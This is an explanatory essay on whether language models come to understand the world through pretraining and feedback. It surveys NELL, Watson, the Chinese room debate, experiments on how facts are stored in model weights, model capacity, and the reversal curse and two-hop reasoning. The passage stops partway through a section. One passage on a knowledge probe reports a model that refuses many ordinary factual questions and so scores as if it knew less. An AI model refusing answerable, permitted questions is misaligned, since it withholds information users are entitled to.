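# Whether machines gain understanding by reading the web and learning from feedback

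## The claim, its history and how language models are trained

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which engineers set by training the network to predict existing writing. This writing, called the model's corpus, comes from encyclopaedias, books, computer code and much of the public web. ChatGPT and its competitors are language models trained further on example answers, people's ratings and problems whose solutions a program can check.

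Some people think this process produces more than fluent prose. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, claimed in 2024 that language models had "learned to understand human language" and picked up some common sense from massive amounts of text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes the remark in its review of more than forty years of dispute over whether running a program could amount to understanding.

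The view combines two claims. The reading claim is that a machine comes to know about the things a corpus describes by processing the whole corpus. The feedback claim is that ratings, corrections and checked answers then make the machine more reliable. Either claim could be true without the other, though they are easy to confuse because commercial chatbots are trained in both ways. Suppose a network absorbs a great deal of medicine by reading, but the people who rate its answers are not doctors and prefer soothing ones. Feedback would then make the network less reliable, even though it kept its medical knowledge. Or suppose reading teaches only habits of wording. Staff could still correct wrong answers one at a time until the machine got the ten thousand most common medical questions right, and it would be reliable on those questions without knowing medicine. A finished chatbot's exam score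 therefore doesn't show which stage of training produced it.

### Machine reading before language models

The ambition is older than the technology. In 2006 Oren Etzioni, Michele Banko and Michael Cafarella, computer scientists at the University of Washington, urged their field to take up "machine reading", by which they meant the understanding of text by a program without human supervision. Their motive was a bottleneck. In later lecture slides Etzioni started from the premise that artificial intelligence needs knowledge in massive quantities, and listed some ways of getting it from people: the Cyc project, online games, volunteers. He concluded that the acquisition had to be automatic. *Machine Reading & Open Information Extraction* (2011), a set of slides based on his work, puts the task in one line:

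R(C) + B → B′

A reader R goes through a corpus C and, using background beliefs B, arrives at a set of beliefs B′. What a machine gets from a text therefore depends on B, and a mistake in B can lead to new mistakes in B′.

A demonstration soon followed. In January 2010, Tom Mitchell's team at Carnegie Mellon University set the Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, running around the clock. The researchers gave it 10 to 15 true examples of each category and relation, such as "Anger is an emotion", and the program searched web pages for more, combining several kinds of evidence. For example, a phrase of two capitalised words ending in "Peak" probably names a mountain, as does a phrase that often follows "I climbed". By October, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, the program had accumulated nearly 440,000 beliefs.

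*Machine Learning Project at Carnegie Mellon* (2010), a blog post that reproduces parts of a New York Times report, includes Tom Mitchell's account of how NELL came to make mistakes about baked goods. NELL at first classified pies, breads and cakes well. Then its noun-phrase classifier put "Internet cookies" under baked goods. Because NELL had processed the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies", it also classified files as baked goods when it processed "I deleted my files". "It started this whole avalanche of mistakes," Mitchell said. The team had left NELL alone for its first six months and found that accuracy lagged badly in about a quarter of the categories and relations. From June they checked each category and relation for about five minutes every two weeks and corrected the blatant errors.

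NELL is a small example of both halves of the claim. From reading, it gathered hundreds of thousands of statements, many of them right, but none ruled out the possibility of deleting a biscuit from a computer. Correction helped, but this kind of correction only removes a bad entry and whatever would have followed from it, without supplying the missing knowledge of what food is.

IBM's Watson was a more public success. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* reports that over several years the system had taken in Wikipedia, other encyclopaedias, dictionaries, religious texts, novels and plays, and that it played without an internet connection. For each clue it ran hundreds of algorithms, which proposed answers, scored them and looked for supporting evidence. Watson's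 confidence in an answer rose as more algorithms reached it independently, and above a set level it pressed the buzzer. All this took about three seconds. Watson finished with $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 and Rutter's $21,600.

Watson also made a famous mistake in the category "US Cities". The task was to name the city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????", with the question marks signalling low confidence. So the system correctly estimated that its answer was unreliable, even though it plainly had a poor grasp of the category.

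IBM describes Watson as able to understand questions in natural language. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, replied in the Wall Street Journal under the headline "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". The blog post *Just FYI* reproduces the core of the essay, which argues that Watson has symbols and rules for manipulating them but no way to get from the symbols to what they mean. "Symbols are not meanings," Searle wrote. He applied to Watson his older Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Roger Schank, whose story-processing programs of the 1970s had prompted that thought experiment, came to a similar view of Watson. By 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that Watson "doesn't know what it is saying".

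In his reply, Searle does not dispute what Watson did on the night. IBM counted taking in a question and returning the right answer as understanding, but Searle thought understanding required something that no number of right answers could establish. People now have the same disagreement about language models, which work quite differently from Watson.

### From text to chatbot

NELL stored its beliefs as separate entries that a researcher could look up and delete. A language model has no such list and instead stores everything it retains from its corpus in its weights.

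Training begins by cutting text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments that need not match units of meaning. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network then turns each number into a vector, a long list of values that later layers revise using the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Attention, the mechanism that brings in this context, computes for each token a weighted mixture of information from the others, with more weight on the relevant ones.

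At the end of all this the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the line "To be or not to", after which a decent model will put most of its probability on "be". Training consists in reducing a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network predicted the text:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log P_θ(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

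θ stands for the weights, N is the number of tokens in the text, and the sum runs over all N tokens. For each token tᵢ, the formula uses the probability that the network assigned to it based on the tokens before it. If the network gave "be" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the sum, but if it gave 0.01, the token adds about 4.6. An optimisation algorithm calculates the small change to each weight that would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of text. This process is called pretraining, and its corpus often contains trillions of words.

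The formula provides the best initial argument for the reading claim. Many texts mention the capital of Australia, and a network whose weights somehow contain the fact will predict those texts better, and so have a lower loss, than one whose weights do not. But the formula has no term for truth. The target at each position is whatever the author wrote, so learning a popular misconception lowers the loss for the same reason that learning a fact does.

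Pretraining yields a base model, which Millière and Buckner call a "highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". It continues text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a question may be another question, as on an exam paper. Post-training makes the model answer instead. Engineers first train it on selected pairs of prompts and good responses, which teach it the form of a conversation. They then adjust it towards the kinds of answer that people rank highly, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Keller and Eisenmann also include the training of "reasoning" models, which generate intermediate working before they answer. All these steps alter the weights that pretraining set.

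### Weights and conversation

Telling a chatbot something usually does not change its weights, even though people say it "learns". The network takes the conversation so far as input, and its next answer depends on that input. If a user tells a chatbot that a café has moved to Mill Street, it can use the fact for as long as the sentence remains in its input. Someone else who asks about the café an hour later gets no benefit. A product with a "memory" can save notes and add them to later inputs, but this also leaves the weights unchanged. The new address enters the weights only if the company trains the model on it.

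*Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science, uses separate terms for this distinction. A "trained system" is the network with its weights frozen. An "embedded system" is the same network with something to draw on while it runs, such as a search tool or a person's instructions. In a "distributed system", the network and the person count as one unit. These terms are useful when, for example, a model solves logic problems only if a person lays out the steps for it. The claim that it understands logic may then be false of the frozen network and true, at most, of the network and the person together.

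In one respect, this arrangement is a step back from NELL. Carnegie Mellon University quotes Tom Mitchell as complaining that the machine learning programs of 2010 analysed one data set, gave an output, and then "you turn them off". NELL was meant to keep learning as people do, and a correction made one day shaped what it extracted the next. A language model has taken in far more text, but between rounds of training its conversations do not change its weights.

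### What "understanding" could mean

By late 2022, the debate over language models was prominent enough to warrant a survey. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) asked whether these systems understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in any humanlike way. (Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute is not the Tom Mitchell who built NELL.) According to Keller and Eisenmann's summary, Mitchell and Krakauer take understanding to involve causal knowledge about concepts, where concepts are internal models of the outside world and of oneself. A system could pass many exams and still fall short of this demanding standard.

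Chen and colleagues show how much depends on the choice of standard, without choosing one themselves. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time, and ask which has the deeper understanding of falling objects. LOOK-UP contains a table of actual observations and scores 83% on a test. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and scores 76%.

If understanding means performing well on the test, LOOK-UP understands better than EQUATION, because it scores seven points higher. Most people will resist that conclusion, and a natural response is to ask about cases outside the test. If LOOK-UP's table has entries for two seconds and three seconds but none for two and a half, it has no answer for that case, while EQUATION returns about 31 metres. Understanding in this sense is the ability to draw the right inferences, particularly about what would happen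 if things were different. It is still a matter of behaviour, but over a wider range of cases than a fixed test covers.

Another way to resist the verdict is to compare how the two systems work inside. EQUATION contains an explicit representation of how distance depends on time, and LOOK-UP contains a list. On this view, understanding something means having an internal model whose structure matches it. But a system might have such a model and never use it. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who regularly misapplies it; we would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. So understanding also requires using the model, which makes behaviour relevant again.

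Reference, which is what a word or an internal state is about, depends on a system's history as well as its present abilities. When an image classifier outputs "class 949", the class concerns strawberries because the training pictures were of strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. History can also change the ranking of the two programs again. If LOOK-UP's entries came from real measurements, it has a direct link to real falling objects, whereas EQUATION's origins are unspecified.

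Some philosophers also require conscious experience for understanding. Chen and colleagues cite a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is, meaning that the girl has not experienced it, even if she knows the word. Searle came to tie understanding to consciousness in general, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can hold that a program might create understanding without experience, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding language. If understanding does require experience, present experiments cannot settle whether machines understand, because there is no accepted way to measure experience in a machine.

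These distinctions determine what a given result shows. Someone who equates understanding with test performance will count a high score as understanding, while anyone else will count it only as evidence of understanding, whether good or bad. The distinctions matter less for the feedback claim, which is about reliability, so one could accept it in full and still agree with everything Searle wrote about Watson. The reading claim is ambiguous until its defender specifies which kind of understanding a machine is supposed to gain from the corpus.

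### What the training objective leaves open

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a popular argument that rejects the reading claim without any experiments. The argument is that because a language model learns to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all it does, and so it cannot reason or understand. Keller and Eisenmann quote an example from David Leslie, who writes that language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence" and so lack the basic capacities for semantics. His description may be fair, but it doesn't follow that the models lack those capacities.

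Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in the inference. It overlooks post-training, which optimises the network for things other than predicting its corpus, and it treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does. The second mistake matters more, because the inference fails even for base models, which have had no post-training. Keller and Eisenmann make the second point with an analogy to evolution, whose objectives are as simple as staying alive and reproducing, but which has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. The analogy shows that a simple objective can give rise to complicated means of achieving it, but finding out whether next-token prediction has done so in a particular network requires examining its internals.

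Not every argument from training is a fallacy. Mathematicians can prove that networks of a given design cannot solve certain problems without modification, and Millière and Buckner accept that training only on text may limit what a model can represent. But they reject inferring what a model cannot do from its training objective alone.

Researchers have examined a modest case, subject-verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", English requires "are", though the nearest noun is singular. A network that matched the verb to the closest noun would give "is" the higher probability. Modern language models favour "are", and they get agreement right across many constructions of this type. Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which subject and verb stood side by side, and the models still got the agreement right when many words came between. Lasri and colleagues erased the information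 about singular and plural from a network's internal activity, and agreement suffered, which is good evidence that the network had been using that information. Training on prediction had produced something more structured than a tally of neighbouring words. But number agreement is a fact about English sentences, so a critic who thinks that language models contain only patterns in wording can accept these results. A harder test would be whether models also represent facts about the situation a sentence describes, such as where the keys are.

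## How facts in text become stored in a model

A model stores facts from its training text in its weights during pretraining, though no part of pretraining exists for that purpose. Nobody marks the factual sentences, and the optimiser adjusts the weights in the same way after an encyclopaedia entry as after a joke. To study how a model learns a fact, researchers insert invented facts into the training text, because the model can't have learned them anywhere else.

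### One fact, many exposures

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed pretraining from saved copies of OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish copies from different points in training. The researchers added short passages about imaginary things to the training data, such as a fortieth government of Mars led by someone called Zorgon. After each training step, they measured the probability that the model gave to the correct ending of a test sentence. Some test sentences were taken directly from the passage, some reworded it, and some combined several of its statements.

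Soon after an exposure, the probability of the right ending jumped. It then sank as training moved on to other text, until the next exposure lifted it again. The jump was largest for sentences in the original wording and smallest for those that combined statements. The decline followed a regular curve. If R is the fraction of the gain that remains, then between steps t₁ and t₂ after the peak

change in R ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

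so the model loses about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. In a half-trained model with 7 billion weights, a was 0.25 for original wording when the passage came round in identical copies, and 0.21 when each copy had new wording. Identical copies produced higher peaks but faster forgetting, and by the end of the experiment the two methods had come out roughly level.

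Chang and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns a fact only if the fact recurs before the gain from its last appearance has faded. If it does, the gains add up until the model can produce the fact without being prompted with its original wording. If it doesn't, each exposure starts from almost nothing, however long training goes on. This "learnability threshold" would explain why models do poorly on obscure subjects. They also found that a model with 7 billion weights gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion, while a model that had processed 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had processed 170 billion. Long training apparently helps by giving more facts the chance to recur often enough.

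Real facts behave much as this account predicts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested an OLMo model on 1,197 facts in twelve languages. For each fact, they counted the documents in the corpus that mentioned both halves, such as "France" and "Paris". After 400,000 training steps, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the chance of correct recall was 0.93. English recall reached about 80% by 50,000 steps and barely rose after that.

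How often a fact appears in the training text predicts average recall much better than it predicts whether a model will recall a particular fact. The best cut-off for English, 108 documents, separated recalled facts from the rest with 82% accuracy, which is barely better than marking every fact as recalled. The count is also crude, because a page can mention France and Paris without saying that Paris is the capital. Some facts that were rare in other languages were recalled anyway, with help from English.

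### What has to form first

The OLMo models could already handle English when the Martian government appeared in their training data. To study what happens earlier, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small networks from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a name and six facts, including birthplace, university and employer. They tested each person's facts in sentence patterns that training had never used for that person, so reciting a memorised sentence would not help. This separates what they call memorisation, which is tied to a particular piece of text, from knowledge, which they define as stored information "abstracted from the specific form in which it was encountered".

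Learning went through three phases. The network first picked up general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Its performance then plateaued at the best level possible from knowing the population's statistics but nothing about any individual. The length of this plateau was almost directly proportional to the number of people. The network began to learn facts about individuals only after this plateau.

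During the plateau, the network's scores stayed flat, but it was forming attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the place where the answer is due. Until these patterns exist, when the network fails to predict "Shanghai", most of the resulting corrections go to irrelevant words and few reach the name. Zucchet and colleagues checked this by restarting training with attention patterns copied from a network that had passed the plateau, and the new network skipped the plateau.

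The route also formed sooner when the data was uneven, with a few people appearing very often, but the network then took longer to learn facts about rarely mentioned people. Well-known subjects may therefore help build the machinery that later stores facts about obscure ones. However, further training on new people quickly corrupted the facts the network had stored about earlier ones.

### Memorised but out of reach

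*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) used invented biographies to test whether a model that can recite a text can also answer questions about it. This is hard to test with web data, because the corpus may contain the question as well as the answer. Allen-Zhu and Li invented biographies for 100,000 people, with six facts about each, and pretrained a model on them. They then trained the model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the same questions about the other half, whose facts had appeared only in the biographies.

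A model trained on one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, predicted the first token of each fact in a biography with over 99% accuracy but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model more than five times larger failed in the same way after 1,350 passes through the text. Accuracy on the test questions rose to 96.6% when the training text included five biographies per person, reworded and with the sentences shuffled.

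Reordering sentences improved accuracy more than paraphrasing, which people often credit for this result. Shuffling the same six sentences into five different orders, with no rewording, brought accuracy to 70%, while rewording alone brought it only to 41%. The reason is where the model stored the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity, at successive points in a biography. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe could identify the employer about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had tied "Meta Platforms" to all the words before it, including the birthday, the home town, the university and the degree, rather than to Anya Briar Forger. A question supplies only the name, so most of those words are missing. In the model trained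 on varied biographies, probes could identify all six facts immediately after the name.

The result for birth dates supports this explanation. In the single biographies, the birth date always came directly after the name, and it was the only fact the model recalled fairly well, at 33%.

When Allen-Zhu and Li gave varied biographies to only a group of "celebrities", recall also improved for people who had just one. Including questions about half the people in pretraining, instead of leaving them until afterwards, raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6% even with single biographies. So a text that appears in only one version can still be useful to a model that has learned from other material how to store such texts.

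In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained tiny networks on 100 arbitrary pairs of tokens embedded in ten kinds of meaningless filler. The networks took longer to learn a pair when it appeared in more kinds of filler. But in some set-ups, a pair that had appeared in too few kinds never became usable in a new one, however long training lasted. When training was short, moderate variety worked best. These networks are much simpler than a commercial chatbot, but the result makes it less likely that the biography findings are specific to biographies.

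### Retelling and rewording

Most of what people hope a machine will learn from a textbook can be explained as well as reworded, whereas a birthday can only be reworded. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, therefore worked with 36 whole documents: twelve computer science papers, twelve opinions of American federal appeals courts and twelve medical case reports. All appeared after the cut-off date of the OLMo-2 corpus, and a search of the corpus for each title and ten sentences from each document found no matches.

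The researchers then continued pretraining OLMo-2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, adding material on these documents to ordinary text at each of 100 steps. One version used the original documents. Another added nine paraphrases of each. A third also included "auxiliary views", in which another model retold the content as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. A fourth used only these retellings. Every version contained the same number of tokens about the documents, so adding retellings meant repeating the originals less often.

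The tests covered facts stated in a single sentence of the original and inferences that require putting statements together. In the run closest to real pretraining, which restored a 7-billion-weight model's original settings and data, the multiple-choice scores were:

| Text about the documents | Facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals | 37.2% | 42.1% |
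| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and retellings | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Retellings only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Training on the original documents for a hundred steps raised scores by three percentage points on factual questions and less than one on inference questions. Training on retellings alone raised them by eight and nearly ten points, even though that model had never been trained on the documents from which the factual questions came. It was worse than the others at completing a sentence with the exact phrase from the original, and the model trained on a mixture of originals, paraphrases and retellings was best.

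Retellings made little difference in a model with 1 billion weights. They helped at 7 billion, and the benefit increased with size up to 32 billion, the largest model tested. In five models from other families, with 7 to 12 billion weights, adding retellings to paraphrases raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.3 points on facts and by 0.3 to 5.9 points on inferences.

Lee and colleagues have good evidence that the model writing the retellings did not add the test answers or knowledge of its own. Only 33% of the answer phrases in the factual tests appeared anywhere in the retellings, compared with 70% in the originals. They also repeated the experiment with eleven set-ups for writing the retellings, and found no correlation between the writing model's knowledge of the subject and how much the trained model learned. The writing model with the least knowledge produced the most effective text. Retellings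 written by people, taken from the web, gave a similar pattern, but that trial covered only two documents.

Lee and colleagues conclude that broader conceptual understanding helps a model to memorise particular facts, but this interpretation is less secure. Retelling a fact may simply surround it with more cues, as shuffling did in the biographies, so that the model can recall it in response to more questions. The gain on inferences is harder to explain this way, although a textbook chapter may well spell out a step that a research paper leaves to the reader. Training on paraphrases also changed the weights more than training on the mixture with retellings did, and the researchers take the smaller change as a sign of a more general encoding. That is plausible, but the size of the change is weak evidence of what the model has stored.

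The same experiments help explain why Chang and colleagues saw little benefit from paraphrases while Allen-Zhu and Li saw a large one. Lee and colleagues point to batch size, the number of text sequences in each update, which was 2,048 for Chang and colleagues and 96 for Allen-Zhu and Li. In a small batch, a model given only the original text improved for about 20 exposures and then got sharply worse because it was overfitting to one wording. Paraphrases delayed this decline. In a large batch, the surrounding text has the same effect, so paraphrases add little.

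In Etzioni's formula for machine reading, the result depends on background beliefs as well as on the text, and an experiment by Lee and colleagues shows some sign of this. They replaced some of the paraphrases with textbook chapters that covered what a reader would need to know beforehand but left out the new findings themselves. The best improvement on inferences was about the same as with paraphrases alone, so background helped roughly as much as further repetition, at least for these models, which had gaps in the relevant basics.

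Results from a hundred steps at the end of a long training run may not hold for the whole of pretraining. The Russian technology company Yandex trained a model with 80 billion weights on 17.5 trillion tokens and reported in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) that methods of rewriting data that had worked in short runs needed substantial revision before they helped at full scale. In trial runs of 2 trillion tokens, Yandex raised the average score on four sets of factual questions from 55% to 60% by changing only the mixture of training data.

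### How much fits in the weights

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A later version of the biographies has 263 possible employers, so recording a person's employer takes log₂ 263, or about 8 bits. A birth date has 67,200 possibilities and takes about 16 bits. The five facts that vary independently together take about 47 bits per person.

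Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in another part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on facts about up to 20 million such people and calculated from the models' accuracy how much they must have stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter (weight), so one person's facts use the capacity of about two dozen weights. They reached this level only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter. When the training data contained seven parts junk text to one part useful text, also at 100 exposures, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful passages with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

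By this measure, a model with 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The claim depends on a guess about how much knowledge 20.5 billion words contain. It also depends on the model seeing every fact a thousand times during training, which doesn't happen for most facts on the web.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured something more basic. Prediction and compression are two sides of the same thing, because a token to which a model gives probability p can be written in −log₂ p bits, which is the token's contribution to the loss expressed in bits. A model has memorised a text, on their definition, to the extent that it shortens the text more than general knowledge of such texts would:

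bits memorised = length using a reference model − length using the reference model and the trained model

The subtraction is needed because output alone doesn't show whether a model stored an answer or worked it out. A model that gives all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ may have done either. To rule out working it out, Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns and whose information content is known exactly. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, and writing each weight with twice as many digits hardly increased it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to a different set of small models and got about 0.8, so the figure is not universal.

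Now take a model with 8 billion weights and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, an example that Morris and colleagues give from a recent system:

8 billion weights × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

The model can store about one bit for every 520 tokens of its training text, or roughly one bit per page of print. Even if ordinary English were so predictable that recording the exact text took only one bit per token, which is a generous assumption, the corpus would need 15 trillion bits. The model could keep about 0.2% of it, with no room for anything else. This conclusion doesn't depend on the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. The weights take up around 32 gigabytes on disk, or 256 billion bits, so even if every bit stored text, the model could keep less than 2% of the corpus on the same assumption.

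A model can still store particular passages word for word. Hamlet's soliloquy appears in many documents, but the model needs to store it only once, and each copy reinforces it. This is one reason engineers remove duplicates from a corpus. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorise individual samples until their capacity is full and then, as the corpus grows further, store less about each sample and more about what the samples have in common.

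A large model therefore has to compress its corpus and lose most of the detail. It can work like LOOK-UP, the program with the table of falling objects, for at most a small part of what it has processed. But compression alone doesn't make it like EQUATION. A formula can shorten a table, but a zip program can also shorten a novel by exploiting repeated strings, and nobody thinks the program understands the plot. Spelling, grammar, stock phrases and the tendency of certain words to occur together all make text more predictable, and they may make up most of what the weights store. The arithmetic rules out a giant store of quotations, but it doesn't show whether the regularities stored instead concern language or the world.

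Some facts can't be worked out from general principles. A model that hasn't stored the year a provincial museum opened, for example, has to guess it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses such facts to estimate the size of models whose makers keep it secret. Its test has 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. Some of the hardest ask for the field of a computer scientist whose work has only 10 to 50 citations, and for one of their papers, systems, institutions or co-authors. Across 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

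Using the line to estimate size from score gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. This estimate is very rough, and the method is even less reliable for models that often refuse to answer. It gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 only 236 billion weights, far below the estimates for its predecessors. Li attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 refusing more questions, because a refusal scores the same as a false answer. The line also fits closely partly because Li's procedure discarded questions that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong.

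The release dates are more informative than the size estimates. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models recalled no measurably greater share of the facts in Li's questions than older models of the same size. On tests of reasoning, by contrast, small models have been catching up quickly with the large models of a few years earlier.

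## Whether a learned fact survives a change of wording, order or language

Someone who knows that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can answer "Who was the first woman in space?", even if every text they read put Tereshkova's name first. They can also combine the fact with others, and state it in Russian if they speak Russian. A model that has stored the fact, and not just a sentence about it, should be able to do the same.

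Large models now have little trouble with rewording alone. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, both in words close to the article's and in more natural ones. They found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Models have more trouble when the order or the language changes, or when a question requires two facts at once.

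### Order

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, further training (fine-tuning) on a small set of facts about invented celebrities. Thirty of the facts put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and each appeared in thirty paraphrases that kept this order. The largest version of GPT-3 supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. Another thirty facts put the name first, and when given one of those descriptions, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and including other facts in both orders in the training data didn't help.

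*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B", and a model that always swapped the terms would infer from "a dog is a mammal" that a mammal is a dog. The reverse does follow for the invented descriptions, because each describes only one person.

The training objective explains the failure. For the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies", the loss contains the term

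−log P(Abyssal Melodies | Uriah Hawthorne composed)

and no term for the probability of the name given the title. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training therefore changes what the network computes when it processes the name, and leaves what it computes from the title alone. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified network. One block of its weights holds the forward associations and another would have to hold the reverse ones, and training in one direction leaves the second block at zero.

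GPT-4 easily reverses the sentence when it is in the prompt, probably because attention can go from the title in the question to the same title in the sentence and pick up the name beside it. Attention can't look back at a sentence that appeared only in the training data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) found that models generally draw more flexible conclusions from a prompt than from fine-tuning on the same information, although fine-tuned models managed some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure. Lampinen and Chaudhry suggest letting a model draw inferences from its training text in a prompt, then adding those inferences to the training data.

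So the models can make the inference, but training doesn't apply it to the facts they store. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise concludes from controlled data that models understand inverse relations, and finds that training on both orders almost eliminates the gap. More web text won't necessarily supply both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that most facts are rare however large the corpus, and that a rare fact may appear in only one order. They trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but the names intact, and the models became much better at reversals.

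A fix of this kind may add a second memory without connecting it to the first. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid words in the training text and trained models to restore them. On the invented celebrities, accuracy on reversals rose from almost nothing to 45% in one type of model and 86% in another. It fell back to zero when the researchers never hid the name that came first, so the model never had to predict it. The models' internal activity for a fact and for its reverse remained far apart, and a probe could not reliably tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store two separate entries, though their probe could detect only linear relations and might have missed a more complicated link.

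The gap between recalling a fact in its original order and in reverse is now modest in leading models. In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Calderon and colleagues tested newer models on facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as stored if the model could produce it when given the passage that precedes it in the article. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the article's order and 74% in reverse. When it wrote out its working before answering, the gap shrank from nine points to two.

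Reversing the order made multiple-choice questions no harder, but a list of options lets a model check each one in the forward direction. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is among the options, the model can start from Oasis and get to the Boardwalk. The result therefore doesn't show, as Calderon and colleagues infer, that the models have the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it. Writing out its reasoning may help a model in the same way, by letting it propose candidates and then check them.

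### Combination

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and who his spouse was. A model can write "John Lennon" before naming the spouse, or it can answer immediately, but then it must combine the two facts internally.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models, including GPT-4o, facts about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data included two-step questions and answers about 450 such pairs of facts, and the test used 243 other pairs. The models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them in writing. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance unless both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt.

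Balesni and colleagues suspect that the linking name has to play two roles. Learning whom Russ married teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. Once the model writes "Hay", the name is part of its input, and it only has to answer a question about one fact.

An experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, supports this account. They trained an eight-layer network from scratch on symbolic facts and some two-step combinations. It could answer new combinations only if the second fact had already served as a second step in training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance. The lower layers correctly found the link between the two facts, but the upper layers had learned to output an answer rather than look one up, because the lower layers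 already did the lookup for single facts. The network succeeded when the researchers ran the same layers twice, which let the second step use the lookup layers too.

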